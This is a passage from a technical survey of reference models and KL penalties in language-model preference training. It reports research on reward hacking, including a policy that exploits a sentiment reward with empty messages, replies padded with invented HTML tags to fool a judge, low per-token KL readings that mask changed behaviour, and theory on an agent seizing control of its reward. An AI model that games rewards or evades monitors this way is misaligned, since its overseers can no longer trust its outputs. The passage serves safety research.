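*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this weighting affects pairs for which the reference favors the rejected reply. Suppose β is 1 and Δ_ref is −3, so the reference gives the rejected reply about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. When training has raised Δ to −1, the model still gives the rejected reply 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Without the reference in the loss, the weight at that point would be 0.73. Yuan and colleagues call this early drop in weight premature satisfaction.

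Reference models often rank pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref for three reference models based on Llama-3-8B, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. Even the strongest model, which had already been through preference training, ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

Cha and Cho describe a similar problem, which they call gradient starvation. The two papers use the same formula for the weight and conclude that a pair gets too little training when the reference strongly favors the rejected reply, but they differ on when this happens. A model that starts as a copy of its reference starts at Δ = Δ_ref, where the weight is one half, and reaches Δ = 0 only after overcoming the reference's entire preference for the rejected reply. Learning therefore starts normally and then fades, as Yuan and colleagues describe. Cha and Cho instead evaluate the weight at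 Δ ≈ 0, where it is close to zero if Δ_ref is very negative, and conclude that such pairs receive negligible updates. This could hold from the first step if the trained model and its reference started out different.

Whether the fading is premature depends on the goal. If 90% of people prefer y⁺, the expected loss on that pair is lowest at Δ = Δ_ref + ln 9/β. With β = 1 and Δ_ref = −3, that is Δ ≈ −0.8, so even a perfectly trained model would rank the pair wrongly. The arithmetic is the same as in the chief-executive example. DPO's weighting follows from the penalised objective, and a different anchor would give a different result.

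The example's β of 1 is also far higher than the 0.01 and 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues tried for DPO. At 0.1, the weight doesn't fall to 0.12 until Δ is 20 nats above Δ_ref. Long replies can produce gaps that large because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens, but many pairs are probably affected less than the example suggests.

The proposed remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. With the same starting model and settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of the evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and an automated judge preferred its replies to DPO's 56% of the time. The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two chat benchmarks, also relies on a better reference and an extra margin in the loss. In tests on Llama-3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average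 of 8.9 percentage points, 4.7 of which came from replacing negative Δ_ref values with zero.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the replacement. Some preference labels are wrong, and when the reference model ranks such a pair correctly, HyPO trains the model harder on the wrong label than DPO would.

### A reference that has lost rare behaviors

Cha and Cho's main argument is about small models. Developers often distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, then do the preference training on the smaller model because this takes less compute. The distilled model becomes the reference. Distillation tends to keep common outputs and lose rare ones, so this reference has low recall, meaning it gives very little probability to some outputs in the original distribution.

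A low-recall reference could obstruct training in two ways. The trained model starts close to the reference, so it rarely produces the missing behavior for training to reward. When it does produce the behavior, the penalty discourages it from doing so more often. Cha and Cho show that as the reference's probability for an output approaches zero, the penalty on that output grows without limit and outweighs any reward.

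At realistic probabilities the penalty is finite, and its size depends heavily on β. Suppose a kind of reply has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, and training would raise that to one half. The penalty on each such reply would be β·ln(500,000), or about 13β. With β at 0.7, the value in Cha and Cho's language-model experiments, the penalty is 9.2, which exceeds the maximum reward of about 8.5. With β at 0.01 it is only 0.13. The sampling problem is harder to fix, because a model that starts as a copy of the reference will still produce the reply only once in a million attempts, whatever β is.

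Cha and Cho first tested the argument on points in a plane, where they could control recall directly. The true distribution had eight Gaussian clusters. They fitted a model with six clusters to it, then distilled that model into one with four or three. In the example they plot, distillation hardly changed how plausible the model's samples were, and their average log-likelihood under the true distribution stayed at −2.27. But coverage fell, and the average log-likelihood of true samples under the model dropped from −2.01 to −2.96.

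Cha and Cho compared two pipelines for training a model to concentrate on one chosen cluster, with a reward that peaked at the cluster's centre. One pipeline distilled first and then trained the small model, using the small model as the reference. The other trained the six-cluster model and then distilled the result to the same small size. They ran the comparison over 20 random seeds with PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that judges each output against the average of a group). In nearly every setting, training before distillation earned more reward and placed samples closer to the target.

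Longer training did not fix the distil-first pipeline. With β at 1 or more, it sometimes covered the whole distribution better than the other pipeline, but only by spreading its probability widely and missing the target. Its results also varied more between seeds, except when DPO used a fixed dataset.

The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, with the 1.7-billion-parameter version standing in for the true distribution. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter model on ten million texts sampled from it, all beginning with "The", and distilled that model into a 135-million-parameter one. Another distilled model supplied the reward by scoring how likely each text was. With PPO, aligning the 360-million-parameter model before distilling it produced a final model with better reward, closeness to the target and recall, averaged over three seeds. With DPO, the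 same order improved reward and closeness to the target but slightly lowered recall. Cha and Cho conclude that alignment should come before distillation.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the reference, though the advice may well be good. The two pipelines use different references, starting models and model sizes in preference training, and any of these could explain the gap. A cleaner test would train the 135-million-parameter model twice from the same starting point, once with itself as the reference and once with the 360-million-parameter model.

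The language-model experiment is also a poor test of whether training can recover rare behaviors. The reward came from a model made by sampling the 360-million-parameter model at low temperature, which favors its most likely text, so training aimed at common outputs rather than rare ones that distillation had removed. Cha and Cho themselves list other limits, including the small models, the noise-free reward and the single prompt.

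### Changing the reference alone, and combining several

Other experiments have changed the reference while keeping the starting model fixed. In the Llama-3 tests by Yuan and colleagues, replacing the SFT reference with a preference-trained one raised average scores by 2.7 points, or by 4.1 when the loss also included the extra margin.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found that the choice of reference mattered much less. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, using seven references of up to 14 billion parameters, and concluded that a reference is mainly a check on grammar and coherence. They compared it to the zero in ridge regression, which pulls coefficients toward zero to keep them stable, without assuming that zero is the right answer.

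Their measure may explain part of the difference. They counted how often the trained model gave a higher probability per token to the preferred of two ready-made replies. That count would not detect habits that a model picks up from its reference and shows only when it writes its own replies.

Wu and Echarghaoui set out to test whether several references work better than one, since a model might be able to draw on the strengths of each. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the anchor that results from combining them. If the penalty is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, the combined anchor is a weighted geometric mean of the references, rescaled to sum to one. With forward KL, it is their ordinary weighted average.

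Suppose one reference draws chief executives as men 90% of the time, the other does so 50% of the time, and both have equal weight. The geometric mean gives 75% men and the ordinary average gives 70%. The difference is much larger for rare outputs. If one reference gives a reply a probability of one in 100 and the other gives it one in a million, the geometric mean is about one in 10,000 before rescaling, and the ordinary average is about one in 200. If either reference gives the reply zero probability, so does the geometric mean. So under the usual reverse KL, adding a broad reference to a narrow one cannot restore anything the narrow one has lost completely.

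The earlier method, by Le and colleagues, uses an even stricter approximation, the harmonic mean. This depends mostly on the reference that gives a reply the lowest probability, and in the same example it is about one in 500,000. Wu and Echarghaoui tested this method, a related one that averages the DPO losses across references, and several new ways of setting the weights. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone with DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, one combination scored above the single references, though not by a convincing margin, and the original methods failed to train.

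These runs were small, with 5,000 training pairs each, but their results give little reason to prefer several references. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that multiple KL terms may pull the model in conflicting directions.

### Resetting the reference during training

A fixed reference can increasingly hold a model back as training improves it. One solution is to replace the reference with a copy of the current model at regular intervals. Ackermann and colleagues tried this with GRPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a separate "gold" reward model to evaluate the summaries. The table shows how often this reward model gave the trained model's summary a higher score than the one in the dataset.

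| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If each of i rounds reaches its optimum, the original reference is multiplied by exp(i·r/β) overall, the same factor as in a single run with penalty strength β/i. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker or gradually decreasing β would work as well, and found that lowering β could not match the resets on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

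Their explanation is that resets change how training proceeds, even if in theory it should reach the same result. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the gradients shrink and the model settles where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward. Their measurements on the same Pythia model showed that the reward model was more accurate there, so the next round started with a more reliable reward signal. Training with resets also took many more steps.

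The advantage of resetting the reference did not carry over to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, resets and a fixed reference were within a point of each other for the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models, and the fixed reference did better for the 3B model, 52.8% to 49.2%.

The evidence is mixed for DPO. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets changed summarisation results by less than two points in either direction. Yuan and colleagues tested the same idea, called TR-DPO, on a chat benchmark and found gains over ordinary DPO of 1.4 to 7.5 points across their four main settings.

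### Training without a reference

Some methods have no reference. SimPO, a form of preference training, drops Δ_ref and trains on the model's own margin. In the main comparisons by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, including by 30.7% to 24.3% on one benchmark with a Llama-3 base model. The full version of HyPO scored higher than both, at 34.7%, which suggests that a reference is still useful for the pairs it ranks correctly.

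Developers have moved away from the reference model most in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DAPO, a 2025 open recipe for training reasoning models, has no KL term. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as other open models whose developers dropped the term, and Kimi as one whose developers kept it for stability. Lambert also describes 2026 recipes for tool-using agents without a reference penalty.

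A rule that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the model moves away from its starting point, so one of the penalty's original purposes largely disappears. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rewarded models either with a rule that checked the answer and its format or with a score from a language model acting as judge. They also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients and needs no reference model. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on the test problems.

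| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, training without a penalty left the larger model almost unable to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalised training produce replies full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this, but gradient regularisation did better in every row, so a reference is not the only protection against an unreliable reward. They caution that their method could favor wrong answers if the reward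 is consistently wrong over a wide range of similar replies.

Another option is to keep the reference model but rely on it selectively. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies the penalty at each token by a power of the reference model's certainty, which leaves the new model freer to explore where the reference is unsure. This method beat the standard penalty on addition problems, but it does not help where the reference is confident and wrong.

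### The original model as a guard in later fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can use the original model as the reference, because they trust it more than the customers' data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty toward the original, aligned model would prevent it.

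Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to between 4% and 26% of general questions when trained without a penalty pulling them toward a reference model, and to between 0.4% and 2.2% when trained with it. The penalty also reduced the share of incoherent answers from at least 11% on every dataset to at most 2.3%.

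The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues designed an arithmetic task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at the 0% or 1% measured before training.

On two more realistic tasks, the penalty did little or no harm. Accuracy on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a smaller model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

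The results probably differ because the original model assigns almost all its probability to one meaning of the plus sign, so the penalty is large whenever the new task requires another. The model has had little training on Faroese, but it has no strong tendency that conflicts with the task. The Faroese answers are also phrases taken from the provided text, and the model may already assign them fairly high probability.

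Kaczér and colleagues found that a data-based defense avoided this problem. They mixed in ordinary instruction examples, equal to 5% of the customer's data, and chose the ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, and the model still learned the swapped symbols. They recommend this method over a KL penalty.

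A penalty also works only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty. This could be a problem for schedules that weaken the penalty over time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies one such schedule as a defense against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait never appears in them. The timing and strength of the penalty determine how much of the task the model learns and how much of the unwanted trait it avoids.

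### When a reference helps

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They trained a very small, single-layer language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, it learned to solve every training problem but eventually gave only one route for each, and its accuracy on new problems then declined. With the penalty, it kept giving a variety of routes but solved fewer of the training problems.

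In their analysis, the optimum has the usual closed form, with the chance that a step belongs to a valid route as the reward and λ as the penalty strength. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model must choose between a step that always leads to a valid route and one that never does. Training multiplies the odds of choosing the good step by e², or about 7.4. This raises the probability of choosing it from 50% to 88%, or from 1% to only 7%, depending on the original model.

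Wang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps when the original model is already capable and hinders learning when that model is weak. The other experiments mostly fit this conclusion. They also show that the reference needs to be broad, because a model that starts from a narrow one rarely samples the outputs it lacks. The penalty also helps more when the reward is easy to exploit, as it was with the language-model judge.

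A model can be a good reference for one task and a bad one for another that looks almost the same. In a test by Kaczér and colleagues, the KL penalty raised accuracy from 37% to 48% when arithmetic symbols kept their usual meanings. The same penalty toward the same model prevented any learning when the symbols swapped meanings.

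## Does staying close to a trusted model keep a model safe?

In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a penalty toward an aligned model prevented most of the harm from bad fine-tuning data. A more ambitious hope is that a very capable system, trained on a reward that is slightly wrong, would still avoid disaster if it had to stay close to a model of careful people. The argument goes like this:

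1. Some trusted policy, such as careful humans, avoids the outcomes people fear.
2. The reference model, which learned to imitate those humans, approximates the trusted policy.
3. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference therefore has a small KL divergence from the trusted policy.
4. So the trained model avoids those outcomes too.

A developer needs the middle part of this argument if the reference model learned to predict human text, because that model only approximates the people who wrote the text. Kaczér and colleagues could omit that part because their reference was the model they trusted.

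### What a KL limit rules out

A KL limit, like the KL penalty, excludes whatever the reference rules out. It also restricts how often the policy can do things that are very unlikely under the reference. Always doing something the reference does one time in a million uses ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of KL divergence, so a limit of 10 nats for a whole conversation prevents it.

Total variation, another common measure of distance, protects much less than KL. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Under a limit of 0.01, a policy could move 1% of its probability from ordinary behavior to a single disastrous action, even one that the reference never takes. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) proved that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize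 expected reward. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. They consider KL the better safeguard, although most of their paper is about how KL can fail.

The protection from a KL limit also weakens quickly as the budget grows. If the trusted model does something one time in a million, a policy with a budget of 10 nats can do it up to 76% of the time.

### Why an imitator is a weaker anchor than the people it imitates

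Cohen and colleagues start with a coin-flip example. Suppose the trusted policy never produces heads, and an imitator that has seen only tails gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator is 0.005 nats, so the imitation is very good. Suppose the trained policy then copies the imitator exactly. Its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes produces heads.

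KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are both close to a third can still be far from each other. Training the reference to imitate the trusted model reduces KL(trusted‖reference), and the penalty limits KL(π‖reference). Even together, these don't limit KL(π‖trusted), which is the quantity the safety argument depends on.

Their main theorem shows how a reward could turn such small errors into a serious problem. It concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction in which every computer program that could be producing the data is a hypothesis. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. The imitator updates these weights as it observes people's actions, and predicts the next action by averaging over the programs.

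The proof takes each program that might describe the people and adds an instruction to start maximising reward once a certain event happens for the first time. Until then, the altered program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so past data can't lower its weight relative to the original's. Only the extra code does that, and if the instruction takes Δ bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.

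When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns some probability to a sudden switch to maximising reward, even if the people it imitates would never make one. Making the switch adds at most about 0.69 nats of divergence from the imitator for each bit of extra code. This increase happens essentially once, because the imitator then updates toward the programs that predicted the switch and assigns a higher probability to continued reward maximisation.

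The penalty depends mainly on how much code it takes to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions, and doesn't depend on how long the policy keeps acting afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person in the past month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

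The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue from earlier work that it often would be, for example because an agent could secure the highest reward by taking control of whatever assigns it. The theorem proves that a policy can maximise reward with only a small penalty, but it doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

The theorem also does not show that a limit of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe, because an instruction of 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of text, would use up to 693 nats. It is more worrying for agents that act for a long time, since an allowance of only 0.001 nats per action adds up to 1,000 nats over a million actions.

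Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it formally models extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a failure in that setting should worry people who are building ever better predictors.

### A test with Mixtral

To test whether a real language model leaves similar openings, Cohen and colleagues used the open model Mixtral-8x7B in the version trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation and also served as the reference. A policy trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher and received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, so the researchers built a policy that could not exceed a set KL limit for the whole conversation.

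With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. After both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the teacher could continue while using almost no more of its budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more rewards. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on the same strategy but only partly succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

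If a policy always behaves in a certain way and its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the reference must behave that way in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the silent policy is further from real people than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

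That comparison rests on a guess, because no one can compute how likely the people who wrote Mixtral's training data were to produce a given conversation. Using another language model as the trusted policy would have made the distance measurable. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. They acknowledge that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. They also acknowledge that the theory requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

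When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the same total KL budget, the average KL per token fell. Yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Someone monitoring KL per token during training can therefore see a low value even when behavior has changed completely, if the policy uses most of the budget early and adds little KL afterward.

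### An anchor that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different anchor, a "pessimistic" imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible explanation of how the people it imitates behave. Suppose two explanations remain plausible. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. The pessimistic imitator gives them 60%, 10% and 0%. In the remaining 30% of cases, a person chooses the action.

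If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people. This supplies the step that failed in the safety argument. The imitator's low probabilities make it a safe reference here, although giving rare outputs too little probability is a handicap for a reference in preference training.

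The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless we have strong reason to think the group covers every explanation that matters. The method also needs people available to answer its requests, although in theory these become rare over time. And a system that must stay close to human behavior may never perform as well as it could.

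Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that developers could run on existing models. It combines several models when they generate an answer, and does not train a new one. With three models, two of which are assumed to be safe, it works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and sample a reply from it.
2. Compute the reply's probability under all three models.
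3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three.
4. If no reply passes after R attempts, give no answer.

A reply to which all three models assign the same probability always passes. If one model has a hidden fault and gives a harmful reply a probability of 0.3, while the others give it one in a million, the reply passes about once in 100,000 attempts. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe" and doesn't require knowing which models are safe.

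The guarantee offers little protection if all the models share a weakness, and some prompts do break the safety training of many models at once. A more practical problem is that even harmless language models often assign very different probabilities to the same long reply, so the method would rarely answer.

### When the reward is wrong

Even a reference that copied careful people perfectly would not guarantee a good result. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's real value and X is the measurement error. They show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often the reference produces outputs with extreme errors.

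A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can slightly increase how often it produces outputs with rewards above a very high threshold. These outputs are rare under the reference, but not so rare that the KL penalty outweighs their rewards. As the threshold rises, the policy can keep the same average reward while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks toward zero.

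The table illustrates this with rewards that, under the reference, average zero and follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example. The last column gives the highest average reward a policy could reach with the same KL if the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Reward threshold | Outputs above it | KL from reference (nats) | Average reward, heavy tail | Best average reward, normal |
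|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.34 |

If the extreme rewards come from measurement error, the outputs that earn them are no better than average, so the gain of 15 has no value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing useful. Whether it also does harm depends on what the high-scoring outputs are.

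The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of real value. Kwa and colleagues prove that real value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that real value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. Without independence, the real gain can disappear. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for mediocre outputs, so selecting for very high scores picks out mediocre outputs.

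They also measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for token sequences with erroneously high Starling rewards. The highest-scoring one they found received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02.

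This is reassuring about heavy tails in these two models, though a better search might find worse sequences. Open-ended rewards can have this problem, unlike rewards with a fixed maximum, such as a pass or fail on a mathematics question. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded for its profits. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and capping the reward would teach the agent to ignore huge losses.

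Reward models have failed in practice despite light tails. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. The gold score R rose and then fell, following the curve R = d(a − b·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and real value are not independent, because the features that fool a reward model also make replies worse.

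In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, since the score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They also found that KL is a poor measure of how strongly a method has optimized a model. Picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL of only 5.9 nats from the starting model, while reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL for a similar gain. They warned that a tiny, targeted change could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL, as Cohen and colleagues later described in detail.

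More recent experiments suggest that the penalty can do more than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run in their AlpacaFarm tests early, based on its results during training. The KL penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over training without one, depending on model size. Gao and colleagues had cautioned that their own result might depend on the training settings.

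Changing the reward may work better than staying close to the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that policies cannot easily exploit its errors. A KL penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one, the unpenalised policy did better, even though it moved far from the reference.

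### Stricter limits and quantilizers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defend staying close to a base policy but propose a different way to measure closeness. They assume that the measured reward correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Under this assumption, they derive a lower bound on the true reward using the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which rises much faster than KL when a policy does things the base policy rarely does. If training pushes this bound above the base policy's true reward, the new policy is a real improvement.

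They also compare the situations a policy ends up in, as well as its individual actions, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of giving insulin to patients with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. On this task, where scores are in thousands and nearer zero is better, the base policy scored −72.6, the best KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, and the best χ² penalty on situations and actions together gave −47.6. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, and χ² was barely better than KL (16.94 to 16.81). Both were far better than no penalty (9.16). Comparing situations as well as actions could matter more for agents that take many steps.

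Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use a stricter rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they should serve its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 10%. With that cutoff, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution.

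The next table shows how much more this rule guarantees. A top-10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, a χ² divergence of 9 and a total variation distance of 0.9 from its base. Each row uses one of these figures as the only limit on a policy and gives the highest probability the policy could then assign to a single bad outcome.

| Limit | Outcome is one in a million under the base | One in a billion | Impossible |
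|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| KL of 2.3 nats | 20% | 13% | 0 |
| χ² of 9 | 0.3% | 0.009% | 0 |
| At most ten times as likely | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 0 |

The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes many choices in a row, because each choice can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions. Ten successive choices from the top 10% could make a sequence ten billion times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee holds only if the stated goal never underrates actions by more than a fixed amount, though it may overrate them.

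Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a flawed score as the goal and human play as the base distribution. The quantilizers beat score-maximising policies in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, about a hopping robot, and only when they picked from the top 1%. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation as a safeguard, because the added safety would not be worth the reduction in an agent's abilities across the board.

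A quantilizer also needs a base distribution that somebody has good reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, where it is safe to pick without inspecting each one, but it leaves open where a trusted base distribution would come from. If the base distribution is a learned imitation of people, the quantilizer magnifies the imitator's mistakes. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in 10,000 to an action that a careful person would never take. If that action ranks highly, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will choose it one time in 100.

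## Anchoring to a stated target

Datasets, earlier models and imitations of careful people all pass on the faults of whatever produced them. With a normative target, the developer instead specifies the desired distribution directly. They might decide that half of all generated biographies should be about women, or that a quarter of the people in pictures should be 40 or older. They then need a way to train toward that target and a rule for everything it doesn't cover.

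### Each output, or the spread of outputs

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) separates "pointwise" from "distributional" requirements. A pointwise requirement applies to every output, for example that each text must be about sport. A distributional requirement applies to the outputs taken together, for example that half of them must mention a woman.

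An ordinary reward model scores one text at a time, so it suits requirements that each text can meet or fail on its own. A 50% target applies to a set of texts, so a single biography of a man can neither meet nor miss it. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* that a function that scores one sample at a time generally can't measure whether a population has the right proportions.

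A developer might try anyway by giving one point for each biography of a woman. The hundredth such biography adds as much reward as the first, so without a penalty the highest-scoring model writes only about women. With a KL penalty, the optimal share is below 100% and depends on β and on the earlier model. If 10% of the earlier model's biographies are about women, the optimum is 50% only when β is 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. When β is 0.1, the optimum is 99.96%.

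### The closest distribution that meets the target

Khalifa and colleagues work out the right number in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the requirement as an average. Let φ(y) be 1 if biography y is about a woman and 0 if not. The target is that φ averages 0.5 over the model's outputs. (A pointwise requirement is the special case where the average must be 1.)
2. Of all the distributions with that average, take the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.
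3. Find the number λ that defines this distribution.
4. Train the model toward it.

As long as some distribution meets the requirement, step 2 has exactly one answer. When the required average lies strictly between 0 and 1, it has the form

p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λφ(y)) / Z

With several requirements, each has its own φ and λ, and the exponents are added together. The resulting distribution has the same form as the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective, with λφ(y) in place of r(y)/β. The developer sets the proportions and computes the reward that produces them, whereas in ordinary RLHF the developer sets the reward and accepts whatever proportions result.

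If 10% of the original biographies are about women, the odds that a biography is about a woman are one to nine. The formula multiplies those odds by e^λ, so even odds require λ = ln 9, or about 2.2. Each biography of a woman becomes five times as likely, and each biography of a man falls to five-ninths of its old probability. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 nats.

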